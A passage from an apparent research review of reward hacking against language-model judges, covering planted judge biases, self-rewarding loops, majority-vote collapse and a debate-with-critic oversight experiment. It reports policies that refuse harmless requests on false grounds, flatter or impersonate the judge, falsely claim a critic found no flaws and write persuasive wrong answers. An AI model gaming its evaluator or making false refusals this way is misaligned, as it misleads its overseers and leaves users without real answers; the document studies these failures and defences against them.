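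The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in good and poor answers before any exploitation began. A ratio of 0.53 means the odds of finding self-praise in a good answer were about half those in a poor one. Training that rewarded good answers therefore discouraged self-praise at first, and the bonus took longer to outweigh this. As with the covariance result for sycophancy, the effect of rewarding a feature depends on what accompanies it in the policy's own answers. Within each set of prompts, exploitation began later in runs with a lower odds ratio, but six runs with one small model are too few to establish a general rule.

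Because self-praise started late, a developer who inspected either run at step 400 might have concluded that the policy would not exploit the bias. Two other runs, tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench, showed no exploitation, but Wang and colleagues suggest that the policy rarely produced those features and might have found them with more training.

Once exploitation began, the feature usually became at least 40% more common over the next 100 steps. The exception was format on VerInstruct, where the share of high-scoring answers with the feature took about 140 steps to grow from 20% to 30%. This was probably because the required layout was hard to produce. When asked for it directly, the untrained model succeeded 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. Changing the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0 had little effect on how quickly exploitation spread.

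However, the self-praising model trained on VerInstruct scored higher than the model trained without a planted bias, 10.5 to 8.5, on Arena-Hard, a benchmark on which a language model compares answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that some of the learned habits also appeal to the Arena-Hard judge.

As a safeguard, the researchers built an agent that searches training logs for the start of exploitation. It is given the prompts, answers, total scores and rubrics, but not the separate bonus. By comparing early and late answers, it found the exploitation in all six runs, and its estimates of the starting step were off by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that read each step in isolation missed three of the six. Because all six runs contained exploitation, the comparison doesn't show how often the agent raises false alarms.

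Real judges are unlikely to add a fixed bonus each time a feature appears, and the "ordinary" score also came from a language model with its own biases. The experiment shows how a policy finds and exploits a bias, but it does not measure how common such biases are.

### Judges that reason before they score

Superficial features might have less influence on a judge that writes out its reasoning before giving a score. To test this, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, score a large collection of answers from 0 to 9, and treated its scores as the gold standard. They then trained smaller judges from the Qwen3 family to predict those scores.

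Some of these judges gave only a score. Others first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and were then trained with reinforcement learning to predict its scores. Each judge then provided the reward for training small policies for up to 1,200 steps of GRPO, and gpt-oss-120b scored the policies on 1,000 new prompts. In the table, agreement is 100 when a judge's scores match those of gpt-oss-120b perfectly.

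| Judge used for training | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Outcome according to gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, score only, with rubrics from gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, imitated reasoning of about 43 tokens | 79.9 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, imitated reasoning of about 200 tokens | 86.0 | Better, but below the last two rows |
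| 8B, imitated reasoning of about 980 tokens | 89.3 | High scores |
| 4B, imitated reasoning at the same high setting | 85.9 | High scores |

Judges' agreement on a fixed set of answers predicted training results poorly. The judge with the highest agreement led to reward hacking, while the 4B reasoning judge, with lower agreement, produced policies that gpt-oss-120b scored highly. Larger judges that gave only a score delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it, and a KL penalty did not prevent it either.

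Despite these figures, long reasoning did not solve the problem. The policies' scores had risen slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then suddenly much faster. Liu and colleagues read about 100 answers from a policy based on Llama 3.1 8B and trained with the 4B reasoning judge, and found that it had stopped attempting the tasks. It refused harmless requests on false grounds and added misleading text to persuade the judge that its answers were good. The researchers rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions several times to warn it of this pattern, but the model still failed to detect it.

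Nobody had given the policy examples of these false statements. It produced them because they earned reward. The judge's approval had come to depend on an answer's claims about itself, as in the runs with planted self-praise, but here nobody had planted the bias.

Other judges gave high scores too. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the judge, this policy scored 89.6%, ahead of the far more capable Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. A second Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3 on both. It had also learned to mislead the judge, partly by adding requirements that GPT-4.1 often mistook for the user's own. Two policies based on Qwen models did not score as high on Arena-Hard, so exploiting one judge does not guarantee success with another.

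The importance of imitation suggests that a small judge that learns to reason like gpt-oss-120b probably acquires some of its weaknesses, so a policy that exploits the small judge can also exploit the large one. A judge that gives only a score has weaknesses that gpt-oss-120b doesn't share, so its scores diverge from gpt-oss-120b's when a policy exploits them. If this is right, a developer could notice when the apparently worse judges failed but would miss the same failure in the apparently better ones, because they had acquired weaknesses from the model used to check them.

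*Kimi K2* reports that K2 scored 85.0% on the same creative writing test. There is no sign that it did so by similar means, and users also placed it fifth overall in over 3,000 blind votes on Chatbot Arena. But the experiment by Liu and colleagues shows that a high Arena-Hard score alone can't establish how well a model writes.

### Removing one bias at a time

As with agreement, developers can try to subtract a bias from the reward. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tried this with length in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained a small Llama model with Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the five preference models in the earlier tests, and deducted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens in an answer. They ran each version four times.

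The penalty made answers shorter, as intended. It also made the policy express more confidence and answer fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have concluded that the penalty worked.

Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, even though this preference model had scored firm wrong answers above hedged ones. A bias in a preference model is therefore a reason to check the policy for the same bias, but doesn't prove that the policy has learned it.

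Lamparth and colleagues attribute the result to optimization shifting from length to another feature that earns reward. The length penalty may also have discouraged hedges directly, because they make answers longer. A 12-token caveat reduces the reward by about half a point under the lighter penalty and nearly a full point under the heavier one. Shorter answers also leave less room for reasoning, which might explain part of the drop in accuracy.

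Corrections like this are hard to evaluate because developers usually test them on a fixed collection of answers. A common method uses such a collection to estimate how many points each extra word earns, then subtracts the points due to length from each score. The corrected scores no longer rise with length on that collection, so a test on the same answers always succeeds. But the trained policy may write quite different answers, which the test doesn't cover.

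For example, a preference model might add half a point per 100 words up to 300 words and nothing after that. If every answer in the collection is shorter than 300 words, the correction will subtract half a point per 100 words at any length. A 600-word answer would then lose 3 points, although the preference model had added only 1.5 for its length, and the policy would learn to leave out useful material.

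Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on the fixed collection alone can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or overcorrects, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer in the collection. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with the evidence needed to make this distinction.

They recommend applying the corrected reward to at least two policies, through best-of-N selection or training, and reporting any changes in length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness. Fein and colleagues had done part of this for their own length correction. When the corrected preference models chose the best of 64 answers to school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

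K2's rubrics may have replaced one bias with another in a released model. Moonshot designed its prescriptive rules to prevent reward hacking, and one of them stops the model from praising its own answers. But according to the appendix, the rules also exclude unfavourable self-assessment, including "I might be wrong". A ban on only favourable self-assessment would not penalize honest doubt, though it would not reward it either. The Kimi Team suggest that future versions of the rubrics may cover calibrated uncertainty in more detail.

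## A model trained on its own verdicts

Moonshot kept updating K2's critic with results from tasks that a program can check. In a simpler loop, a model scores its own answers, learns from the scores and repeats the process, with no outside result to correct it. Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta tried this in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). They thought a preference model trained once on human labels limits how good a policy can become, and hoped that a model judging its own work would get better at judging as it got better at answering.

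### Three rounds of self-reward

Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers from the public Open Assistant collection and on 1,630 examples of judging. Each judging example had a short justification and a score out of 5 that agreed with human rankings. They called the resulting model M1.

M1 then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored every answer three times. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores became a labelled pair, and DPO on 3,964 of these pairs turned M1 into its successor, M2. M2 then labelled 6,942 pairs of its own answers, which were used to train its successor, M3.

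The rubric offered one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It didn't mention truth or correctness.

| Measure | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as judge | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Average answer length, in characters | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Agreement with human rankings when judging | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy on school mathematics (GSM8K) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
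| Accuracy on factual questions (Natural Questions) | 35.5% | 33.1% | 31.9% |

The win rate doubled, but the judge was another language model, GPT-4, and the answers also more than doubled in length. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain some of the gain. Three of them also compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and their preferences agreed with GPT-4's. This check was small and measured preference rather than accuracy.

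The last two rows of the table show tests scored against reference answers, and scores fell on both. Yuan and colleagues describe results on such tests as roughly unchanged, and suspect that their training prompts had little to do with what the tests cover. The declines are small, but there is much better evidence that M3 writes answers a judge prefers than that it makes fewer false statements. Yuan and colleagues left open whether reward hacking can happen in their loop.

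### Whether the judging improves too

Training on the 1,630 judging examples raised the model's agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%, before it had learned anything from its own verdicts. Agreement rose only 3 more percentage points between M1 and M3.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) repeated the loop with the smaller Llama 3 8B, and chose the shorter answer when scores were close. Over four rounds of plain self-reward, the model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 27% to 35%. On 170 pairs that GPT-4 had labelled, the model's agreement with GPT-4 went from 57% to 53%, then 56%, then 53%, which is hardly better than guessing. But agreement rose from 55% to 64% on pairs of the answers that the model itself scored highest and lowest.

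To remedy this, *Meta-Rewarding* had the model compare two of its own judgements of the same answer and learn from the one it preferred. This raised the final win rate to 39% but also made the judge lenient. When two judgements gave different scores, the model at first preferred the higher score 63% of the time, and one round later 98% of the time. After two rounds, the average score had risen from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to tell good answers from better ones. Agreement with human rankings improved only temporarily.

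Other follow-up papers differ on how much a model's judging improves. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) found only limited gains from plain self-reward with Mistral 7B, and an external preference model did better. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) had the model judge mathematical reasoning step by step, and reports that its judging improved along with its mathematics. In *J-Zero* (2026), which adapts a judge to the latest version of the policy, the judge's accuracy rose from 92.6% to 94.0% on a standard test and from 85.1% to 89.9% on hard pairs. But tests like this use a fixed collection of answers, and Liu and colleagues found that accuracy on such a collection poorly predicted what happened when a policy trained against the judge.

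*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) makes a theoretical case for repeating the loop, arguing that further rounds reduce the influence of a poor starting model. According to this theory, the model becomes more stable in the early rounds by rewarding its own high-confidence answers rather than by fitting anyone else's preferences. This stability is useful if the model's confident answers tend to be right.

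### An answer key that the judge never sees

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested whether a model's verdicts on its own answers stay accurate when the model is trained on them. The model, Qwen3-4B, answered GSM8K word problems and then judged its answers without a reference. A separate program compared every final answer with the correct number. Zhou calls this check a hidden anchor because its results were never given to the judge or used in training.

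Zhou deliberately kept the policy's accuracy low by switching off its reasoning mode and limiting it to a final answer and a short trace of its working. The policy got 20.9% of the test problems right. The same model solved 93% of them when it worked them out itself as a judge.

In each round, the policy wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions. The judge scored each answer between 0 and 1 and accepted those scoring 0.5 or above. DPO then trained the policy to favour accepted answers over rejected ones. After two rounds, Zhou tested the policy on 1,319 other questions, and repeated the experiment three times. On average, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 0.716 to 0.938, while accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202. When the loop was extended to five rounds, acceptance stayed near 0.9 and accuracy showed no statistically significant change.

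To find the cause, Zhou ran the same algorithm on the same questions but rewarded exact matches with the correct number. Accuracy rose by 3 percentage points, and the judge–truth gap changed by less than one point. The judge's reward, not DPO itself, therefore caused the inflation.

The model in this loop is both policy and judge, so training might simply have made it a more lenient judge. Zhou checked this by having a frozen copy of the original judge grade wrong answers from before and after training, on a sample of 128 questions. It accepted 65% of the earlier ones and 89% of the later ones, so the answers themselves had changed. The later wrong answers it accepted were shorter on average, with tidy structure and incorrect arithmetic, whereas Yuan and colleagues' answers had become longer.

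### How accuracy limits the gap

Let a be the policy's accuracy, f the false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts) and m the false-negative rate (the share of right answers that it rejects). The judge accepts a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f of all answers, and subtracting the accuracy, a, leaves the judge–truth gap:

gap = (1 − a)f − am

Before training, a was 0.209, f was 0.651 and m was 0.036. The gap was therefore 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 = 0.515 − 0.008, or about 0.51. Out of 1,000 answers, the judge accepted about 201 of the 209 right ones and 515 of the 791 wrong ones.

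More than two-thirds of the final gap of 0.74 existed before training. Training added about 0.23, almost entirely by raising f. In the run with the smallest effect, f rose to 0.906 while m hardly changed.

Since f can't exceed 1, the gap can't exceed 1 − a as long as training doesn't lower accuracy. This is close to plain arithmetic, though Zhou presents it as a falsifiable bound. The bound is useful for identifying where a large gap is possible.

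| Policy and task | Accuracy before training | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K, reasoning off | 20.9% | 73.5 points | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K, reasoning off | 32.0% | 62.0 points | 93.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, similar problems, reasoning on | 83.6% | 8.6 points | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 89.3% | −4.1 points | Not reported |

With reasoning switched on, the gap was small only because there were so few wrong answers. The judge still accepted more than half of them, which a developer who measured only the gap would miss.

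TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions, so it is the task here most like the Great Wall question. Self-play didn't inflate the judge's verdicts on it, and the judge accepted fewer answers than were right. The formula shows that even a far from perfect judge can produce this result. At an accuracy of 89%, rejecting one right answer in ten lowers the gap by 9 points, while accepting half of the wrong answers raises it by only 5 or 6. The result is reassuring about this model on these questions, but it doesn't cover misconceptions the model itself holds. The test can't have included many of those, since the model scored 89%.

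A hard task can lower accuracy just as suppressed reasoning does. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning normally, write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and then choose among them as a judge. With one program per problem, the gap between the judge's verdict and hidden tests was 20 points. When the judge chose from all 16, the gap grew to 59 points, but the share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

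Inflation doesn't occur every time. With Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, as both policy and judge on GSM8K, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and didn't rise in the other two. Accuracy stayed flat in all five. The effect was also weaker for a Llama policy that started as a strict judge of its own answers, accepting only 13% of the wrong ones. Zhou tested no policy or judge with more than 14 billion parameters.

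### Wrong answers that persuade other judges

If the policy had learned only the quirks of its own judge, a different judge would catch the errors. Zhou had several models grade the policy's answers from one run, without training any of them.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the policy's own judge | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
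| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

This run had the smallest effect. Across all three runs, the unanimous panel of three judges ended up accepting an average of 65% of the wrong answers.

Llama's acceptance of wrong answers rose by only 9 points, so some of what the policy learned was specific to Qwen models. But Llama's verdicts had become nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. It now accepted about 65% of right answers and 57% of wrong ones, compared with 75% and 48% before.

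Zhou explains the panel's failure with a simple model in which every judge is more likely to accept an answer the more plausible it looks. If a policy makes its wrong answers look more plausible, every judge becomes more likely to accept them. Requiring a majority or even unanimity doesn't help, because under any rule that counts acceptances in an answer's favour, the chance of passing also rises with plausibility. A panel can reject these answers only if at least one judge responds to something other than how plausible they look.

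Using the panel's unanimous verdict as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers the panel accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which had played no part in the reward, rose from 56% to 85%. Zhou did not test debate, in which a second model argues against the answer.

### Answering before judging

Instructing the judge to check the work did little to stop it from accepting wrong answers. Zhou's ordinary prompt already included an instruction to solve the problem independently. Under a stricter prompt, with instructions to recompute the answer and reject when unsure, the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers in the 128-question sample.

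Zhou then changed the procedure. The judge could still see the policy's answer, but it had to write "My answer:" followed by its own number before comparing the two, and it could accept only if the numbers matched. It now accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, about one answer in the sample. Its own number was correct 97% of the time.

Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 42, but the policy reaches 48 in neat steps. A judge that starts by reading those steps may find each one reasonable and approve the answer, even if it was told to recompute it. Zhou calls this anchoring. If the judge first solves the problem itself and gets 42, it only has to compare the two answers.

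A judge that solves the problem independently can accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't be higher than its own error rate, which here was 7%. This judge's false-positive rate was 71.9%, so it was not solving the problems independently, whatever its prompt told it to do. Zhou also tried hiding the policy's answer until the judge had finished. On the full test set, the judge then accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones.

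The procedure also worked during training. The judge worked out its own answer without seeing the policy's, and the policy earned reward only if the two matched. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers. Accuracy stayed about the same, so the new reward no longer favoured errors but didn't teach the policy to solve problems without reasoning.

Zhou attributes the improvement to the judge's independence, but room to reason may also have contributed. When Gemma was the policy, Qwen3-4B solved the problems with its reasoning mode on and up to 2,048 tokens, while judges that scored the policy's answer directly had up to 256. A fairer comparison would give both kinds of judge the same allowance.

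The judge in effect writes its own reference answer, and Krumdick and colleagues had already found that this improves its grading only when the answer is right. Zhou saw the same limit on the coding problems. When the judge had to write its own solution first, the gap fell from 38 to 23 points for an 8B judge, and a 14B judge did no better. For the 1.7B judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 59 to 64 points.

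This limits how much answering first can help with successors. Zhou's judge could solve nearly all of the problems, and its policy got most of them wrong only because it wasn't allowed to reason. When a successor is as capable as its judge, the judge again rejects any answer that corrects one of the judge's own mistakes, as Dorner and colleagues described. The procedure also needs final answers that a program can match, which a research report doesn't have.

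### Self-judging that improves accuracy

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, also trained a 4B Qwen3 model on GSM8K using its own verdicts, and at first got the opposite result. The model wrote out a full solution, then estimated the probability of replying "Yes" to "Is the answer correct?", which determined the reward. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as in a parallel run that used the true answers.

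The most likely reason for the difference is that their policy could reason, so it could find right answers. Even Zhou's judge initially accepted right answers far more often than wrong ones. But the small gain from rewarding exact matches shows that Zhou's policy had little chance of becoming more accurate, so its main way to earn more reward was to write wrong answers that looked better. This explanation remains untested because the two experiments also used different algorithms and different versions of the model.

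When Rentschler and Roberts continued training long after accuracy had levelled off, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to produce text that received positive verdicts from the judge. Some solutions relied on formulaic phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", and others repeated the final answer over and over. Averaging the verdicts of four models made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse.

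Rentschler and Roberts kept accuracy stable by putting the true answer into the judge's prompt for 10% of the questions. With 1%, accuracy declined only slightly. But Egashira and colleagues had to use a perfect checker at every second step to prevent collapse, so the amount of ground truth needed evidently depends on the flaw the policy exploits.

In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) chose tasks whose solutions are easier to check than to find. One was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. From 2, 3, 5 and 7, for example, a player can reach 19 as (7 × 3) − 2, and the judge only has to do the arithmetic. The judge was a fixed copy of the starting policy, Qwen 2.5 7B, and received only the final expression, so the policy's commentary couldn't affect its verdict.

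Simonds and colleagues tried four prompts for the judge, and the outcome depended on the wording. With the most explicit prompt, the policy improved by about 20%, as much as it did when a program checked the answers. With the other three, the policy learned to submit wrong expressions that the judge accepted.

The same judge accepted wrong answers and rejected correct ones about 10% of the time on simple integrals, and the policy still improved. On problems from a university integration contest, the policy reached 43% before it stopped improving, perhaps because the judge stayed fixed. Simonds and colleagues also used GPT-4o, which scores 42% on that contest, to judge a policy that started at 50%, and the policy reached 67%. A judge can be worse than the policy at solving integrals and still check its answers by differentiating them.

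### Voting instead of judging

A model can also train on its own answers without judging them. In majority-vote training, the model answers each question many times, and every answer that matches the most common one earns a reward. This assumes that the model gives right answers more consistently than wrong ones.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, applied this method to a 7B mathematics model, with 32 answers per question. On two sets of training problems, the model's best results matched those of training with correct answers. On a third, harder set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about three-quarters of the level that training with correct answers eventually reached, then collapsed. The model had begun to write near-random text followed by the same final answer to every question, which earned the maximum reward because all its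 answers matched. Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping training early, using a small set of questions with known answers to decide when.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from a small model after 846 training steps on science questions. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, the model correctly calculates that it needs 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gives its final answer as 0. In the other example, it derives the right formula for the top speed of a wheel and again answers 0. All its attempts agree on 0, so they earn full reward. Few falsehoods in this literature come with such direct evidence that the model had the right answer, although nobody would believe an answer of 0.

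*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared many rewards built from a model's own agreement or confidence. With all of them, accuracy rose and then fell. In the paper's analysis, these rewards make the model more likely to give the answers it already favors, which helps when its confident answers are right and does harm when they are wrong. The timing of the collapse depended more on the starting model than on the engineering. Rewards based on checks that are easier than the task itself, as in Countdown, kept improving the model without a later decline, though He and colleagues consider that evidence preliminary.

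Small training sets seem to protect against the collapse. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) cites a finding that training was stable with up to 128 problems but consistently led to reward hacking with 512 or more. Its own experiments trace the collapse to a change shared by many problems. Removing that shared component prevented the collapse, and restoring it caused the collapse again. Zhou's policy learned to exploit its judge with only 128 questions per round, so a small training set may not protect against a judge's flaws. *Co-rewarding* (2025) instead takes the reward from a second view of the data or from a model separate from the current policy, and reports stable training.

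*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains why majority voting works even on questions where the majority is wrong. Training adds up the updates from all the questions in a batch and applies the total to one set of parameters. In most of the paper's measurements, a question's own update accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. A wrong label therefore matters little unless other wrong labels push the parameters in the same direction.

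They tested this on one fixed collection of answers from a small Qwen model, comparing the change that flawed labels would cause with the change that correct labels would cause. In the table, 1 means the two changes have the same direction, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative number means they are partly opposed.

| Source of the labels | Wrong labels | Match with the correct direction |
|---|---|---|
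| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Correct labels, some reversed at random | 20.4% | 1.01 (above 1 through sampling error) |
| Correct labels, some reversed according to answer length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Correct labels, more reversed according to answer length | 31.4% | −0.13 |

These measurements support the contrast between judge R, whose errors were random, and judge S, which was always misled by the same phrase. Majority-vote errors resembled judge R's. The values for a preference model and for confidence rewards were slightly but measurably below 1, because both favour the same kind of answer on every question.

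In training runs with a 4B model, majority voting also corrected some of its own errors. Of 66 hard test problems on which the starting model's majority answer was wrong, 13 had a correct majority after 20 steps, although the model had never trained on them. On the full test, training with voting raised the share of problems with a correct majority from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training with correct labels raised it to 84.5%.

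Wilson and colleagues found that even in a short run of twenty steps, errors from successive steps added up slightly faster than random errors would. They expect voting to fail where the same error affects many questions, as with widely held misconceptions. All their measurements come from mathematics, where a model's mistakes on one problem have little to do with its mistakes on the next.

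## An earlier, weaker model as judge, with and without a critic

In both voting and self-judging, the reward comes from the model being trained (the policy). A developer can also use an older, finished model as the judge, but the policy may then come to know more than its judge. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an experiment in which they trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. They then added a critic, which tries to convince the judge that the policy's solution is wrong.

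### A frozen judge that the policy overtakes

Flash Lite belongs to the same generation of Gemini as the policy, but it can stand in for an earlier model because it is weaker and the researchers never update it. On its own, it solved 66.7% of the test problems. The policy started slightly below that and soon passed it, as a successor would. The researchers had reference answers but used them only to measure accuracy, except in a few comparison runs.

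In a post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues say they expect models to judge their successors, partly because a program can run tests on code but can't easily tell whether the code is maintainable. A single attempt at a long task can also run to millions of tokens, too many for people to judge quickly. People would design the rules for judging and audit the results.

The judge and the policy have similar designs and training data. A person supervising a superhuman system might therefore fail in quite different ways from the judge, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment more closely resembles one model supervising the next.

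### Training against the judge alone

In the basic version, the policy reasons privately and then writes a solution that ends in a final answer. The judge reads the problem and the visible solution and decides whether the final answer is correct. It is instructed to ignore persuasive language.

Accuracy on the test problems rose to a peak of 72.6% and then fell, while the reward kept rising. To see how well the judge was doing, Kenton and colleagues calculated the correlation between its verdicts and the truth. If the judge accepts a right answers and c wrong ones, and rejects b wrong answers and d right ones, the correlation is

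(ab − cd) / √((a + c)(a + d)(b + c)(b + d))

The correlation between the judge's verdicts and whether the answers are right is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 6 of the 30 wrong ones. The correlation is 0.69. If the judge later accepts 69 of the right answers and 24 of the wrong ones, its acceptance rate rises from 69% to 93%, but the correlation falls to 0.33. In the experiment, the correlation fell steadily in the same way.

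The policy had learned to write authoritatively, take unjustified shortcuts and declare problems flawed. It also wrote comments as if it were the judge or the critic, although these runs had no critic. About 90% of solutions contained such impersonation when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

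One published solution shows how this worked. During the day a boss adds nine numbered letters to a pile, in order, and the secretary always types the top one. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunchtime, and the question asks how many orders are possible for the typing after lunch. The policy answered 128, assuming that the secretary always types letter 9 next. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after some of the older letters are done, so the correct count is 704. The solution also claimed that the critic, named Bob in the prompts, "can't find flaws", although no such review had taken place, and it repeated the words "To be rewarded". The judge adopted the false assumption and accepted the answer.

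Tricks like these work on almost any problem, whereas a mathematical method works on only some. This may explain why the policy's reward was much higher on training problems than on new ones when it trained on checked answers, while the difference was far smaller when the reward came from the judge. With only a fifth of the training problems, reward hacking came sooner, the opposite of what happened with majority voting.

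Two simple changes to the judging made the results worse. In the first, the judge chose the better of two solutions, in the hope that seeing a correct solution would help it spot a wrong one. The policy learned to exploit the judge even faster, perhaps because a slightly more persuasive solution now earned the whole reward. In the second, the policy had to write short numbered steps. Accuracy peaked lower than before and then fell faster.

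### Debate before 2025

The idea of training models to debate dates from 2018. Two models argue against each other before a judge, and only one can win. Proponents hope that a false claim will be harder to defend than a true one when a skilled opponent is looking for flaws.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this on questions about science-fiction stories that the judge had not read. In a debate, two models with access to the story argued for different answers. In the alternative, called consultancy, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. Debaters and consultants could support their arguments with quotations, which a program checked against the story.

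| Judge | Accuracy with no help | With a lone adviser | With a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The researchers also made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one another model rated most convincing. Language-model judges became less accurate when a lone adviser was more persuasive, but more accurate when debaters were. The result with lone advisers resembles what happened to DeepMind's policy when it had no critic.

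*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on all of them when the adviser was assigned a side at random. The results were less clear when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

These experiments selected persuasive arguments without training the debaters. An early attempt to train debaters did not significantly improve judges' accuracy, but *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported a significant gain. Each debater still had to defend an assigned answer, so the study couldn't show whether debate training leads a model to give better answers of its own.

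### Adding a critic to the judge

In DeepMind's version, the policy chooses its own answer. The same model, prompted as a critic, then reads the problem and the visible solution and writes a critique, which the judge reads before giving its verdict. The solver's reward r is still the average of the judge's eight verdicts, and the critic's is 1 − r. After training, developers keep only the solver's first answer from the debate.

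| Source of the reward | Runs | Peak test accuracy | After the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% | Falls |
| Judge with critic | 4 | 74.7% | Holds steady |
| Checked answers | 1 | 77.3% | Levels off |

Kenton and colleagues say debate recovered 45% of the performance gap, meaning the difference between the judge-only peak and the peak with checked answers. Their more precise figures put that gap at 77.30 − 72.63 = 4.67 percentage points. Debate closed 74.74 − 72.63 = 2.11 points of it, or 2.11 / 4.67 = 45%.

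Because the gap is small, the share recovered is sensitive to error. It would be only 23% if debate's peak were at its lower 95% bound of 73.69%, and 66% if the checked-answer run were at its lower bound of 75.85%. The real uncertainty is greater because the statistics treat several answers to the same problem as independent.

Comparing peaks also makes the judge-only runs look better than they would be in practice. A developer without reference answers wouldn't know when accuracy had peaked, and might keep training long after it began to fall. Kenton and colleagues therefore consider it more important that accuracy held steady under debate than that it peaked two points higher.

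Slower training in the debate run complicates this comparison. To keep training stable, the run used a quarter of the usual learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver. This alone could delay the point at which a policy starts to exploit the judge, but it wouldn't easily explain the higher peak. Matches between earlier and later versions of the solver and critic also suggest that both had largely stopped improving about 40% of the way through, so the steady accuracy wasn't simply an early stage of slow learning. A judge-only run at the lower rate would settle how much the critic contributed.

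In one published debate, the solver had to find the smallest value of an expression. It calculated the value at the edge of a range without checking that any real numbers reach that edge. The critic pointed out that no real numbers do, and the judge worked through the algebra and rejected the solution. In another debate, the solution was correct, but the critic objected to how it handled a special case. The judge checked the algebra and accepted the solution.

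The researchers don't know exactly why debate helps. They suggest that as long as the judge can still tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, the policy keeps gaining more from better mathematics than from better persuasion. Solutions from debate training didn't contain the impersonation that took over the judge-only runs, although in some the policy still relied on shortcuts or declared a problem flawed.

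It's also unclear whether the critic has to learn alongside the solver. When Kenton and colleagues used a fixed critic in preliminary runs, the results were no better than with the judge alone. Yet they cite Gould and colleagues (2026), who found that critiques improved accuracy but optimizing the critic added little. Gould and colleagues selected the best of several answers instead of training on them, which may explain the difference.

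### A weaker judge, and a solver told to deceive

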